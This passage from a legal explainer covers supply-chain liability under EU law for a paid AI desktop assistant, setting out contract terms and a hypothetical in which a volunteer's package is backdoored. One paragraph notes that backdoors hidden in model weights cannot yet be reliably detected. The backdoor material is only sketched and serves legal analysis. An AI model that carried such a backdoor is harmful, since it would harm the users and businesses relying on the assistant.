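| Incident notice | A warning within 24 hours, with the affected versions, their hashes and the credentials to replace |
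| Audit rights | Proof of how the vendor vets extensions, and an independent audit after a serious incident that includes the marketplace |
| Liability | Responsibility for every component the vendor chose, with a higher payment limit for security incidents |

The contract should also let the customer disable the extension, end the contract and recover prepaid fees if the vendor misses a deadline. Otherwise the customer may have to prove a financial loss before the deadline has any effect.

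A small customer often can't negotiate contract terms on vetting and can only compare vendors' standard terms. Contracts also bind only the parties that sign them, so a vendor can pass its contractual duties on to a commercial publisher but not to a volunteer whose free package it downloaded. It could pay the volunteer for support or assign its own engineer to maintain a copy. A large claim may put a small component maker out of business, so the Product Liability Directive allows a vendor to waive, by contract, its right to recover compensation from small makers of software components.

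### An example: a backdoored package in a paid assistant

Suppose an Irish vendor releases a paid desktop assistant in January 2028. The assistant uses a free package that one volunteer maintains. An attacker steals the volunteer's upload token and publishes a version of the package with a backdoor, which the vendor includes in its next update. A small design company in Spain runs the assistant on a laptop. The attacker copies the company's client files, then deletes everything on the laptop, including the owner's family photos.

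| Party | What it may owe |
|---|---|
| Vendor, to the authorities | Reports within the legal deadlines, and possibly a fine if its due diligence was inadequate |
| Vendor, to its users | A warning, a fix and advice on limiting the damage |
| Vendor, to the owner | Compensation for losses from the deleted photos, such as recovery costs, without proof of carelessness |
| Vendor, to the design company | Whatever the contract allows for the lost business files |
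| Design company, to its clients | A warning under data protection law, if the copied files put people's personal data at high risk |
| Volunteer | Nothing under the Cyber Resilience Act or the directive |
| Registry | Probably nothing under those laws, if it only hosted the package for free |
| Attacker | Compensation for all the damage, if anyone can find and sue them |

The owner of the photos has the strongest claim, but they have little market value, and compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law. The vendor could argue that the owner should have kept a backup, and a court may reduce the payment if the owner was at fault. The design company probably lost far more money, but its claim depends on a contract that may limit the vendor's payment to a year's fees.

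The vendor might also argue that nobody could have discovered the backdoor. The directive allows this defence only if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made discovery impossible, so it isn't enough that the vendor's scanner found nothing. The defence looks weak if comparing the package with its public source would have revealed the extra code, as it would have with LiteLLM. It would be stronger for a backdoor hidden in a model's weights, which no current method can reliably rule out.

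Whether to fine the vendor would be a separate question, because the authorities would have to decide how much due diligence was enough. A vendor that pinned the package, waited a week and tested the update would have a much stronger defense than one whose build automatically downloaded the newest version.

The due diligence and SBOM duties would not apply if the vendor had first released the assistant in mid-2027 and had not substantially modified it since December 11 of that year. The vendor would still have to report the attack, and the owner could still claim compensation for the photos.
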